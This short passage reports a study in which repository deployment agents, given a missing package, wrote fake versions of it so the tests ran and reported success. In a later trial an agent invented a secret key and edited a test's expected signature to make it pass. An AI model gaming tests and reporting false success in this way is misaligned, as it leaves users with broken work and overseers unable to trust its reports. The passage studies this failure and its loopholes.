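Narrow rules leave room for other shortcuts. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) tested agents in two systems by making a required package unavailable and asking them to get a project's tests running. Repo2Run told its agent not to change test functions to make them pass, while SetupX had no such rule. In almost every run, the agent wrote a fake version of the package, and both systems reported success. Most agents never opened the project's guidelines for contributors, so they wouldn't have seen a rule placed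 there.

In a later trial with SetupX, a test needed a secret key that wasn't in the project. The agent invented a key and changed the expected signature in the test to match. Repo2Run's rule would have forbidden that change, but it didn't forbid the fake packages, which let the tests run without edits.
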